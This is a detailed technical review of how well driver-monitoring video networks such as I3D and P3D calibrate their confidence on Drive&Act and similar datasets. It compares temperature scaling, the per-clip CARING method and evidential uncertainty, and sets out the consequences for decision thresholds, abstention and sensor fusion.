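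This cannot be the whole explanation, because the variance of the top score also measures disagreement, and it beat plain confidence on driver footage by 1.23 points. The data also differed. The UCF-101 networks classified about 95% of known clips correctly and were tested on unknown clips from another collection, while I3D had to learn harder activities and was tested on unknown clips from the same car. Neither paper reports the mean score for the UCF-101 networks, which would show how much of the difference comes from BALD.

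### Fair ranking, inflated scores

A network can rank unknown actions fairly well while giving nearly all of them scores that look acceptable. For example, Berti and colleagues tested STRM, another few-shot network, on UCF-101 with five examples per action. Its confidence separated known from unknown clips with an AUC of 86.79%. But when they accepted every clip with a score above 0.5 and rejected the rest, only 51.20% of these decisions were right. The test set had equal numbers of known and unknown clips, so accepting every clip would have been right 50% of the time.

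Next they trained the network to spread its scores evenly over the known actions for clips of unknown actions. The AUC rose by less than four points, to 90.35%, but the share of correct decisions at the same cut-off rose to 75.71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering the scores on unknown clips, not from better ranking. A better cut-off could have achieved part of this improvement without retraining, but choosing one requires clips of unknown actions.

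Evidential learning did not solve this problem either. DEAR's ECE was only about 0.03 on known actions. When the test set included unknown actions, it was 0.239 for deciding whether an action was known or unknown, and 0.268 when "unknown" counted as one more class. Without the penalty on misplaced certainty, these errors were 0.256 and 0.284, so the penalty reduced them only slightly.

The size of such an error also depends on the share of unknown clips in the test. In the appendices to *Enlarging Instance-Specific and Class-Specific Information for Open-Set Action Recognition*, Cen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count 3,783 known clips in the UCF-101 test set and 1,530 unknown clips from HMDB-51. Because 29% of the clips are unknown, a network that accepts every clip as a known action can be right at most 71% of the time.

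Suppose 800 known clips score 0.95 and 760 of them are right, so the network is perfectly calibrated at that score. If 40% of unknown clips also score 0.95, adding 400 unknown clips to the test lowers accuracy at that score to 79%, while adding ten lowers it to 94.5%. The AUC would be the same either way. A correct probability therefore requires an estimate of how often drivers do things not on the list, and a benchmark that mixes known and unknown clips in an arbitrary ratio cannot supply one.

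### What evidential uncertainty measures

Critics of evidential learning argue that u does not measure what its name suggests. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) should shrink as training data accumulates. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that it does not shrink for a wide class of evidential methods. With unlimited data and perfect training, the most common versions make the network produce

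α = 1 + ν η(x)

where η(x) is the list of true probabilities for input x, and ν is a number that the engineer fixes through the strength of a penalty in the loss. The quantity of training data appears nowhere in the formula. With three actions and ν = 100, S is always 103 and u is always 0.029. With ν = 10, u is 0.23. In experiments on images, accuracy rose as Shen and colleagues added training data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant.

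DEAR omits the penalty that gives ν its role, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but its loss has a similar weakness because it depends only on the ratio α_y / S. If 70% of clips that look a certain way show eating and 30% show drinking, then α values of 7 and 3 give the same loss as 700 and 300. With two actions, u is 0.2 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. The value of u therefore depends on the penalty added to this loss and on chance details of training.

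Shen and colleagues build on earlier criticism. Viktor Bengs and co-workers argued in 2022 that evidential uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, though Shen and colleagues found errors in the proofs. In 2023, Bengs and co-workers gave reasons to think that no loss function can reward a network for reporting this kind of uncertainty accurately. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) argues that the learned uncertainty does not match a reference distribution that shows what it should be.

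Shen and colleagues themselves give the best defence of evidential learning, explaining why it can still detect unfamiliar inputs. Training makes the total evidence S large on familiar inputs, and S is often smaller elsewhere, so S can rank inputs by familiarity even though its value has no statistical meaning. They recommend estimating uncertainty instead by training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This uncertainty did shrink with more data, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images, but it requires much more computation to train.

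*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites these critiques and studies further versions of the evidential approach. Cotti, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection*, apply it to activity recognition from Wi-Fi signals. They compare each sample's uncertainty u with that of training samples given the same label, and they detect changes of room, person or receiver position with an average AUC of 0.897. Their method needs only relative values of u, so the criticism of its absolute value matters little here. But the activities in their test were all known, so the result is little evidence of how the method would handle unknown ones.

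The Dirichlet distribution also assumes that a person does one thing at a time. In *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) replace it with a separate distribution for each action, so that evidence for drinking no longer counts against talking on the phone. They treat a person as unknown only if none of the person's actions is known, so a driver would count as known if they were drinking, which the network had learned, while doing something dangerous that it had not.

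### Unknown actions in 2026

A 2026 benchmark by Berti and colleagues shows that newer networks have the same problem. They gave each network one or five example videos of each of five actions, then asked it to classify further videos, half of which showed some other action. One of the networks, SAFSAR, builds on a transformer pre-trained on Kinetics. On SSv2, a collection of videos of people handling objects, it still gave many of the unknown clips a confidence close to 1.0.

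With five examples per action, SAFSAR's AUC varied greatly between collections, from 98.03% on UCF-101 to 77.05% on SSv2 and 71.49% on videos of diving, where the actions differ in small details of movement. Opening and closing a bottle in a car are more like the SSv2 actions than like the sports in UCF-101, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to driver monitoring.

They found that on SSv2, the largest logit ranked known clips above unknown ones better than the largest softmax value did, as the toothbrush example would lead us to expect. A small additional network did better still. It receives the difference between a clip's features and those of the closest known action, and learns from examples whether that difference is small enough for the clip to count as known. With five examples per action, it raised SAFSAR's AUC from 77.05% to 81.56% on SSv2 and from 81.79% to 87.94%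 on HMDB-51. The network learned from actions treated as unknown during training, and it still worked on actions that were new in the test.

Networks that classify known actions more accurately also seem to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Berti and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 between the two, though each was calculated from only five datasets, and an easy dataset raises both scores. The DEAR paper compared four networks on a single dataset. I3D was the least accurate on known actions (94.11%) and had the lowest AUC with plain softmax, while SlowFast was the most accurate (96.70%) and had the highest AUC. Cen and colleagues likewise found that richer features help networks reject unknown actions even when the uncertainty score stays the same. Better features may therefore help more than a new uncertainty formula on Drive&Act, where I3D misclassified more than a fifth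 of the clips of known activities.

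## Can the scores be corrected after training?

The scores can largely be corrected, as long as new clips resemble the ones used to fit the correction. Dividing all of I3D's logits by a single number cut its expected calibration error (ECE) on the Drive&Act test clips from 15.97% to 8.55%. A small extra network called CARING brought it down to 6.02%. Neither method changes which action the network predicts. But Roitberg and colleagues tested both methods only on clips from the same driving simulator and cameras as the clips used to fit them.

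### One temperature for all clips

Temperature scaling starts from a network that has finished training. Engineers freeze its weights, run it on held-out clips and choose one positive number τ, the temperature, by which they divide every logit before the softmax:

confidence = maxₐ exp(zₐ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

With τ = 2, the logits (6, 3, 1) become (3, 1.5, 0.5), and the top score falls from 0.947 to 0.766. A very large τ makes all the scores nearly equal (1/34 each on Drive&Act), while a τ close to zero pushes the top score towards 1. Eating keeps the largest logit at any τ, so accuracy does not change.

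The best τ is the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood, on the held-out clips. Setting the derivative of that loss to zero gives a simple condition:

mean of z_y = mean of Σₖ pₖzₖ

The left side is the average logit of the true action, and the right side is the average logit expected under the scaled scores pₖ. In the earlier example, 100 held-out clips each have logits (6, 3, 1), and 80 show eating while 20 show drinking. The left side is therefore 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. The right side is 5.83 without scaling and falls to 5.4 when τ is about 1.64, which gives scores of 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04.

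The fit therefore matches average logits, which is not quite the same as matching confidence to accuracy, so some calibration error can remain even on the clips used for fitting. On the validation clips, the error was 6.59% for I3D and 5.89% for P3D.

With two possible outcomes, temperature scaling can move a score towards 0.5 or away from it, but never across it. If a driver needs a warning in 12% of cases and a network always outputs 0.7, no temperature can bring that score below 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method that also adds a constant to the logit, can bring it to 0.12.

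This limitation matters in driver monitoring. *TriDrive* (2026) tests a network that predicts whether people would label a moment of driving as needing a warning. After temperature scaling, its Brier score was 0.103, against 0.273 for a comparison system based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. With Platt scaling, which also fits a constant, the difference shrank from 0.170 to 0.016, so the lack of a constant in temperature scaling probably explains most of the comparison system's poor result.

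### A temperature for each clip

Roitberg and colleagues designed CARING (Calibrated Action Recognition with Input Guidance) on the assumption that the clip itself holds clues about how far to trust the prediction, such as visible noise. It works in four steps:

1. I3D processes the clip as usual and produces its logits.
2. CARING takes the features from I3D's ninth Inception block and averages them over time, which gives a list z of 1,024 numbers. For P3D it takes 2,048 numbers from the layer before the last.
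3. A network with two layers turns z into a temperature for this clip.
4. CARING divides all the clip's logits by that temperature and applies the softmax.

The formula for the third step is

T(z) = 1 + relu(W₂ relu(W₁z + b₁) + b₂)

where the W and b are learned weights and constants. If the second layer computes −0.5 for a clip, relu turns it into 0 and the temperature is 1, so logits of (6, 3, 1) keep their top score of 0.947. A value of 1 gives a temperature of 2 and a score of 0.766, and a value of 3 gives a temperature of 4 and a score of 0.569.

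CARING's temperature is never below 1, so the method can lower confidence but not raise it. This suits I3D and P3D, but would not help an underconfident network such as STFM, the evidence-based heart-ultrasound classifier in *EV9V*. STFM's fitted temperature was 0.72. Ordinary temperature scaling can also raise confidence, and it left STFM with an ECE of 2.64%.

Roitberg and colleagues freeze the action-recognition network and train CARING for 300 passes over the validation clips to minimize the same cross-entropy loss. The loss is lowest at the minimum temperature of 1 when a clip is classified correctly, but a higher temperature usually lowers it when the clip is misclassified, so CARING has to learn which features tend to accompany mistakes. Features from the middle and late layers of I3D worked about equally well, and better than those from early layers.

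On one split, the average temperature and its spread across clips both rose during training while the calibration error fell. CARING was therefore using the features to vary the temperature from clip to clip.

CARING has about 66,700 parameters, whereas temperature scaling has one. Its temperatures can overfit to chance features of the validation clips, such as the jacket one driver wore in the clips that I3D got wrong. Roitberg and colleagues argue that CARING cannot overfit because it leaves the accuracy unchanged, but fixed predictions do not prevent the temperatures from overfitting. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, also argue that corrections fitted by likelihood are prone to overfitting.

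At least one method before CARING also varied the correction with the input. Roitberg and colleagues mention a 2018 pedestrian detector that computes its own scaling factor. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) lists several later image methods that predict a temperature for each input.

### How much of the error disappears

The next table gives the ECE on test clips, averaged over the three splits of each dataset.

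| Network and clips | Raw scores | Temperature scaling | CARING |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Drive&Act | 15.97% | 8.55% | 6.02% |
| P3D, Drive&Act | 21.09% | 6.41% | 5.26% |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 20.11% | 7.75% | 5.98% |
| I3D, common activities | 13.38% | 6.99% | 5.26% or 6.22% |
| I3D, rare activities | 43.32% | 32.38% | 23.60% |
| P3D, common activities | 19.39% | 5.70% | 4.27% |
| P3D, rare activities | 37.25% | 21.09% | 19.92% |

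The driver study gives two values for CARING on I3D's common activities in different tables. Both are below the figure for temperature scaling.

Most of the improvement comes from the single temperature, which accounts for 75% to 93% of CARING's total reduction in the first three rows. An engineer who can fit only one number to a few hundred clips would still remove much of the overconfidence.

In their introduction, Roitberg and colleagues put CARING's error at about 2.5% when there is enough training data. This matches the 2.57% for I3D's common activities on the validation clips. CARING was trained on those clips, so the figure to use is the test error of 5.26% or 6.22%.

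P3D had a larger error than I3D before correction but a smaller one afterwards. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found similar changes in ranking among image transformers, where ECE before temperature scaling had little correlation with ECE after it. Raw calibration is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network if engineers plan to correct the scores. Roitberg and colleagues still recommend I3D because it is more accurate and its error after CARING is less than one percentage point higher.

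The remaining error on rare activities looks alarming, but part of it comes from sorting clips by the action that really took place. The results for single activities are still useful for showing which mistakes CARING fails to notice:

| Activity | Recall | Mean confidence, raw | Mean confidence, CARING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 95.10% | 97.96% | 93.84% |
| Eating | 86.42% | 93.26% | 80.99% |
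| Fetching an object | 76.03% | 93.77% | 79.42% |
| Placing an object | 66.77% | 93.03% | 75.90% |
| Opening backpack | 0% | 98.82% | 82.69% |
| Taking laptop from backpack | 0% | 85.25% | 70.08% |

I3D misclassified every clip of someone opening a backpack and correctly classified most clips of eating. Even after CARING lowered the confidence scores for both activities, the average confidence was higher for the backpack clips than for the eating clips.

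### Is CARING always the better choice?

In 2021, Roitberg and colleagues concluded that CARING gave the best estimates in all their settings, and their ECE tables support this. The driver study repeats that CARING "consistently yields the best results", but its table of results by camera contains exceptions. The next table compares the two corrections on each video stream, first on the validation clips used for fitting and then on the test clips.

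| Video stream | Temperature scaling, validation | Temperature scaling, test | CARING, validation | CARING, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front top, infrared | 6.59% | 8.55% | 3.04% | 6.02% |
| Right top, infrared | 7.71% | 7.97% | 3.67% | 5.67% |
| Back, infrared | 6.03% | 11.00% | 3.17% | 6.59% |
| Face, infrared | 6.78% | 6.81% | 4.63% | 9.87% |
| Left top, infrared | 5.88% | 7.69% | 2.95% | 5.77% |
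| Kinect, infrared | 5.11% | 7.49% | 2.69% | 6.16% |
| Kinect, depth | 5.82% | 8.32% | 3.44% | 5.50% |
| Kinect, colour | 5.86% | 9.43% | 3.08% | 6.54% |

CARING had a lower test error than temperature scaling on seven of the eight streams. The exception was the face camera, where temperature scaling had an error of 6.81% against 9.87% for CARING. On common activities alone, temperature scaling was also better for the face camera (6.68% against 10.32%) and negligibly better for the left top camera (6.23% against 6.58%).

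This may be because some of CARING's temperatures adapted to the two validation drivers. Averaged over the eight streams, CARING's error nearly doubles from validation to test, from 3.3% to 6.5%, while that of temperature scaling rises from 6.2% to 8.4%. Part of both increases is due to the test drivers being harder, because the raw error rises too, but adaptation to the validation drivers would explain why CARING's increase is steeper. The face camera results fit this explanation especially well, since faces differ more between people than the cabin does. Retraining CARING with different validation drivers would test the explanation.

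The Brier scores do not clearly show which correction is better. On the standard front camera, temperature scaling and CARING both lower I3D's Brier score from 0.19 to 0.17. If the calibration errors were spread evenly over the clips, they would add roughly 0.007 to the score after temperature scaling and 0.004 after CARING, a difference that disappears when the scores are rounded to two decimals. Across the eight streams, CARING's Brier score is lower than temperature scaling's on three and equal on five. Its negative log-likelihood is lower on all eight, though by only 0.01 on the face camera.

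CARING is usually better, but a single temperature is the safer choice for a face camera or when only a couple of people are available for the held-out clips.

### The order of the clips

Both papers describe the corrected networks as better at identifying their own mistakes. Neither reports an AUC or any other measure of ranking, so the claim is untested.

A single temperature can hardly improve how the scores rank inputs. With two classes, it leaves their order unchanged. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) states this without the two-class limit, but with three or more classes the order can change. For example, logits of (3, 0, 0) for one clip give a top score of 0.909, and logits of (3, 1, −10) for another give 0.881. Dividing both sets by 2 changes the top scores to 0.691 and 0.730, which reverses their order. The first clip's top score falls further because two other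 classes gain substantially from the higher temperature.

CARING can reorder clips much more than temperature scaling can, because it gives each clip its own temperature. Roitberg and colleagues show that its scores are spread more widely than the raw ones, especially for wrong predictions. In their two example clips, the score fell from 99.9% to 88.0% for the right answer and from 96.7% to 59.1% for the wrong one. These clips suggest better separation, but two are too few to establish it. A large gain in ranking would probably also have made CARING's Brier score noticeably lower than temperature scaling's.

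Good calibration alone would not make the scores useful. The warning network in *TriDrive* had an ECE of only 2.8% after temperature scaling, but its Brier score was 0.103. Predicting the same probability every time, equal to the share of warnings in the test data, would have given a barely worse score of about 0.108.

### New drivers, the same cabin

A correction fitted on held-out clips assumes that later clips will be similar to them. Roitberg and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is the greatest weakness of such methods.

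In the example with 100 clips, the temperature of 1.64 gave a score of 0.83 where the accuracy was 80%. If the light changes, the network might be right on only 60% of clips. If its logits stay the same, so does the corrected score, which is then 23 points too high. If the logits shrink by a third, the score drops to 0.70, which is still 10 points too high. The temperature would still correct the score only if the logits happened to shrink by the right amount.

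The Drive&Act results do cover one change from the training conditions, because the test drivers appear in neither the training nor the validation clips. Both corrections kept much of their benefit with these new drivers. But all fifteen participants sat in the same simulator, so the results provide no evidence about other cars or about sunlight moving across the cabin.

The results also provide no evidence about a new camera. Roitberg and colleagues describe the results for the eight streams as evidence of generalisation across sensors, but they trained a separate I3D for each stream, and the separate validation results indicate that they fitted a separate correction to each as well. This shows that engineers can repeat the procedure successfully on another camera, but not that they can use a correction fitted on the front camera on the back one.

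### What happens to corrected scores when the input changes

In the classic study of this question, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on normal validation data and then tested the networks on altered data. They used images, text and online advertising records, but no video. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths, and replaced some entries in the advertising data with random ones. The table gives the median ECE over the altered test sets and, for images, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the altered sets exceeded.

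| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertising, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

On images, the old temperature still helped, but the error grew considerably under strong distortions. On the advertising data, it left calibration worse than it was without correction. An ensemble, which averages the scores of several networks trained from different random starts, did better on distorted images. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though a car would have to run all five on every clip.

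Later methods try to adjust the correction to unfamiliar inputs. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, start from an ordinary temperature and change it for each image according to its energy:

F = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Softmax scores depend only on the differences between logits, but energy also depends on their absolute size. Logits of (6, 3, 1) and (−4, −7, −9) both have a top score of 0.947, but their energies are −6.05 and 3.95. The method compares an image's energy with the energies of past right and wrong predictions, then lowers or raises the temperature. Kim and Kwon report good calibration on both familiar and altered images. They also describe an earlier approach that fitted the correction on images with added noise, which worked well on altered images but gave worse scores than no correction on normal ones.

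Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared such methods under more realistic changes, including different hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 classifiers for eight image tasks. Their most useful finding is that the best correction was simple. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting the temperature. With about one texture for every ten ordinary images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under changed conditions as the energy method, which also uses such photographs.

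The textures probably help because no label on the list is right for them, which favours a higher temperature. That would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under changed conditions could come with worse calibration under normal ones. A carmaker would have to decide which matters more. In ensembles, adding textures often made calibration worse under both conditions, and the best approach was to correct each network separately before averaging.

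### Changing the training instead

Engineers can also try to prevent overconfidence during training. The three most common remedies change the loss:

- Label smoothing lowers the target for the true action. With 5% smoothing and 34 actions, the targets are 0.951 for the true action and 0.0015 for each of the others.
- Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the score for the true action. With γ = 3, a clip that already scores 0.9 counts for only a thousandth of its usual loss, so training has little reason to push it higher.
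- Entropy regularisation lowers the loss when the scores are more evenly spread.

The published results for I3D and P3D on Drive&Act do not include these remedies. In tests on images, Roschewitz and colleagues found that label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under changed conditions on seven of the eight tasks, before any correction after training. On two of them, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. Neither remedy was as consistent alone. When they also applied a correction after training, no special loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

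Huang and colleagues warn that training-time remedies can reduce accuracy, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues found similar accuracy with all the losses they compared. Either way, retraining costs money, and it may not be possible if a supplier delivers the network already trained. Starting from a large pre-trained image network improved calibration under changed conditions more reliably than the choice of loss did.

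Research on both approaches continues. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) tests a refined temperature method on distorted photographs and sketches. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) blocks weight updates that would worsen calibration on normal images. It also filters fine detail out of training images, on the theory that changes in conditions mostly affect such detail. This filtering could hurt driver monitoring, which may need fine detail to distinguish opening a bottle from closing one. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most rival methods at every strength of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also tests its method on a language model.

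### The evidence from video and other sensors

There is much less research on moving images under changed conditions. *EV9V* applied temperature scaling to heart-ultrasound video of new patients. The ECE afterwards was 1.63% for TPN and 2.58% for UniFormerV2, though both networks had been only slightly overconfident before. *EventSleep* (2024) compared several Bayesian methods for recognising sleepers' activities with event cameras, which record changes in brightness, and found that an ensemble of approximately Bayesian networks was best calibrated.

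The closest test of changed cameras and lighting comes from robotics, where *VLAConf* (2026) estimates whether a robot controlled by a vision-language model will complete its task. The estimates remained informative when the camera, lighting, background or objects changed, but only after the researchers refitted a Platt correction for each changed set of tests. Even then, the method seems to have given a few failures very high confidence when the lighting changed. If the same holds in cars, a carmaker would need labelled clips from each new camera position, and a correction that is good on average could still miss rare confident mistakes.

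Other changes remove evidence from the clip. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes image corruption, where the right answer stays the same, from clips that contain less information about the answer. For example, if the steering wheel hides a driver's hand, nobody could tell even from a sharp picture whether the hand holds a phone, so confidence should be lower than for the same action in plain view. A single temperature fitted on clips with visible hands cannot adjust for this. CARING might, if its validation clips included hidden hands.

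Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, studied a related task, recognising activities from a phone's motion sensors. Networks trained on one dataset did much worse on others, and they considered confidence percentages too unreliable and hard to interpret in practice. Their system instead shows a green flag for familiar data and a red one for unfamiliar data, based partly on how far a recording lies from the training data.

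*Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (Bhalla, Hellert and Kasneci, 2025) used Drive&Act to study changes of camera view and sensor. Its training method raised the accuracy of video transformers on colour video by almost 50% compared with an earlier method designed only for changes of view. The study measured accuracy but not calibration.

Drive&Act has the data for a calibration test across camera views, because its six cameras filmed every activity at the same time. Researchers could train I3D on the front top camera, fit a temperature and CARING on that view, and apply all three unchanged to the right top camera. They could then refit only the temperature on a small number of labelled clips from the new view. Comparing the two results would show how much of the calibration error refitting can remove, and how many clips a carmaker would have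 to label each time a camera moves.

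## What goes wrong when a threshold on the score triggers a decision?

An inflated score can put a clip on the wrong side of a threshold, so that the car misses a danger, gives a false warning or relies on a prediction it should have rejected. Engineers can often remove this error by tuning the threshold on real outcomes, but this works only for one fixed decision under fixed conditions. It fails when the harm from each type of error changes, when the score is combined with another sensor's output, when people read the score, or when the drivers differ from those in the tuning data. If wrong predictions score as high as right ones, neither a new threshold nor recalibration will help much.

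### A threshold derived from the costs

Let p be the probability that the driver is doing something dangerous, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Intervening costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, so the car should intervene even when there is an 85% chance that nothing is wrong. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an opposite example, in which false positives are four times as bad as false negatives and the threshold is 0.8.

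The formula assumes a real probability. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if a score is calibrated, using it in place of p gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. This guarantee doesn't cover an inflated score. Suppose a network scores 100 clips as "harmless, 0.95", but only 80 are harmless. The score for danger is 0.05, so the car does nothing and misses 20 dangers. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as 9, the total loss is 180, while intervening on all 100 clips would have given a loss of 80.

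Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the general formula for this loss. When the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss per clip is

(C_false + C_miss) × |true rate − threshold|

Here that is 10 × |0.20 − 0.10| = 1, which matches the difference of 100 over 100 clips. When the score falls on the right side of the threshold, the loss is zero, even if calibration is poor. If the network had given danger a score of 0.15 when 0.40 was correct, the car would still have intervened. A small calibration error that moves the score across the threshold can therefore do more harm than a large one that does not.

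The threshold also depends on how common the danger is. If a network learned from equal numbers of dangerous and harmless clips, but only 1% of clips on the road are dangerous, a threshold of 0.1 on its score has to rise to about 0.92. This calculation is short, but it assumes calibrated scores, so the result is wrong when the scores are inflated.

### Declining to use a prediction

A system can also abstain and fall back on a warning, a person or another system. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in papers from 1957 and 1970. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a fallback carries a penalty of c, using a prediction with confidence p carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should use it only when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system accepts a prediction if its confidence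 is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

Chow also found that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold, a result that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. With c = 0.2, the system would misclassify 20% of the last clips it rejects, so rejecting 100 more clips like them would prevent about 20 errors. If the scores are inflated, it would misclassify more than 20% of those clips, which means it rejects too few.

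A system's coverage is the share of clips it accepts. In a constructed example, a system falls back whenever confidence is below 0.9. It accepts 850 of 1,000 clips, for a coverage of 85%. A calibrated network would classify at least 90% of these correctly, so the system would accept at most 85 errors. But this network classifies only 80% correctly, so the system accepts 170 errors.

Under Chow's rule, a cut-off of 0.9 makes sense if an error is ten times as bad as a fallback. The 170 errors and 150 fallbacks are then as bad as 185 errors. Falling back on all 1,000 clips would have been as bad as 100 errors, so this system would do better without its network.

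### What a better threshold can fix

However, engineers can choose the threshold based on observed outcomes instead of taking the score at face value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this removes all the loss from miscalibration, provided that the true rate never falls as the score rises.

Suppose a two-class network's logits are exactly twice as large as they should be. A clip with a true danger probability of 0.1 then gets a score of 0.012. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.012 gives the same decisions as a calibrated network would with the original threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the related point that, for one fixed decision, the score only has to be right at the threshold, and everywhere else the order of the cases is enough.

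Chow's rule has a similar remedy, which is to choose the thresholds that minimise the measured total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only for exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and cites studies in which thresholds chosen this way did better on real data.

Like calibration, this remedy needs labelled outcomes from realistic conditions, but it also has to be repeated for every new decision. If a miss is judged as bad as four false alarms instead of nine, the formula raises the threshold for calibrated scores from 0.1 to 0.2. For the network with doubled logits, the right threshold rises from 0.012 to 0.059, and the engineer can find that value only by going back to the data. A carmaker that uses one network for a chime, a seat vibration and an emergency stop must tune three thresholds, and retune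 them whenever the network changes.

### Why ranking sets the limit

Tuning the cut-off can fix the system with 170 errors only if its higher-scoring clips are more often right. Suppose that 600 of the 850 accepted clips score above 0.98 and that 540 of those are right. Raising the cut-off to 0.98 then gives the intended 90% accuracy but reduces coverage from 85% to 60%. If instead the network is right on 80% of clips at every score above 0.9, no cut-off in that range gives better than 80% accuracy. A perfect recalibration would give all 850 clips a score of 0.80, and the system would reject them all. Rejecting them is correct given those scores, but recalibration does not make the network any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

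*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a network falls short of perfect ranking, in which every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one. With perfect ranking, a network that is right on a share *a* of all clips could accept that share without error. If it accepts a larger share *c* (its coverage), its accuracy can be at most *a*/*c*. I3D was right on 77.8% of the driver clips, so at 84% coverage it could reach at most 92.6%.

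Temperature scaling can do little to reduce this shortfall because it barely reorders the clips. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, it clearly improved calibration but hardly changed the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a check in which engineers train a second model to predict whether the first one will be right. If the second model predicts this better than the confidence score does, the score lacks some of the available information about when the first model is right.

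Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a related loss that persists even when the scores are calibrated. For example, a network might give a danger score of 0.08 to a set of clips, 8% of which are dangerous. In a fifth of these clips, the steering wheel hides one hand and the danger rate is 32%, while in the rest it is 2%. With a threshold of 0.1, the car would not intervene in any of them, although it should in the fifth with the hidden hand. Separating the two groups requires information other than the score, such as whether the hand is visible.

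### Combining an inflated score with another sensor

Suppose a driver's hands are equally likely to be free or occupied before any sensor evidence is considered. A camera network gives a probability of 0.99 that they are free, when the evidence warrants only 0.80. A second, independent sensor produces a reading that is ten times as likely if the hands are occupied as if they are free.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the strength of the new evidence. A probability of 0.99 that the driver's hands are free means odds of 99 to 1. The second sensor's contrary evidence divides these by ten, leaving 9.9 to 1, or a probability of 0.91. The warranted probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 0.4 to 1, or 0.29. If a wrong hand-over is nine times as bad as a needless delay, the car should hand over control only when the probability is above 0.9. The inflated score therefore triggers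 a hand-over even though the driver's hands are probably occupied. To bring the result down to 0.29, the second sensor would have to supply evidence of about 250 to 1.

Tuning the final threshold does not solve this. If one temperature, about 3.3, would correct all of the camera's scores, then another clip that the camera scores at 0.80 should have scored 0.60. The second sensor favours free hands by two to one on this clip, so the fused score is 0.89 when it should be 0.75. The first clip's fused score is 0.91, which ranks it above the second although its true probability is far lower. Any threshold that accepts the second clip therefore also accepts the first.

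If both sensors' log-odds were inflated by the same factor, fusion would still rank detections in the same order, because it adds the log-odds and the factor would multiply the whole sum. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, found both situations when combining pedestrian detectors for colour and thermal cameras. The average miss rate was about 19% for each camera alone and 8.6% after fusion by Bayes' rule. Adjusting the temperature of one detector brought only a marginal gain, probably because the two had the same design and training. But when they added a detector from another group, the result depended strongly on rescaling and shifting its scores. Cars often combine parts from several suppliers, so the second situation may be more typical.

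A safer approach is to measure how strongly each score indicates a pedestrian, rather than treat the score itself as a probability. Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on labelled street scenes and recorded how often each score occurred with and without a pedestrian. If a score near 0.9 is four times as common with a pedestrian as without, it counts as 4-to-1 evidence that one is present. In clear weather, combining these ratios from both detectors raised average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 0.45 for the better single sensor to 0.59.

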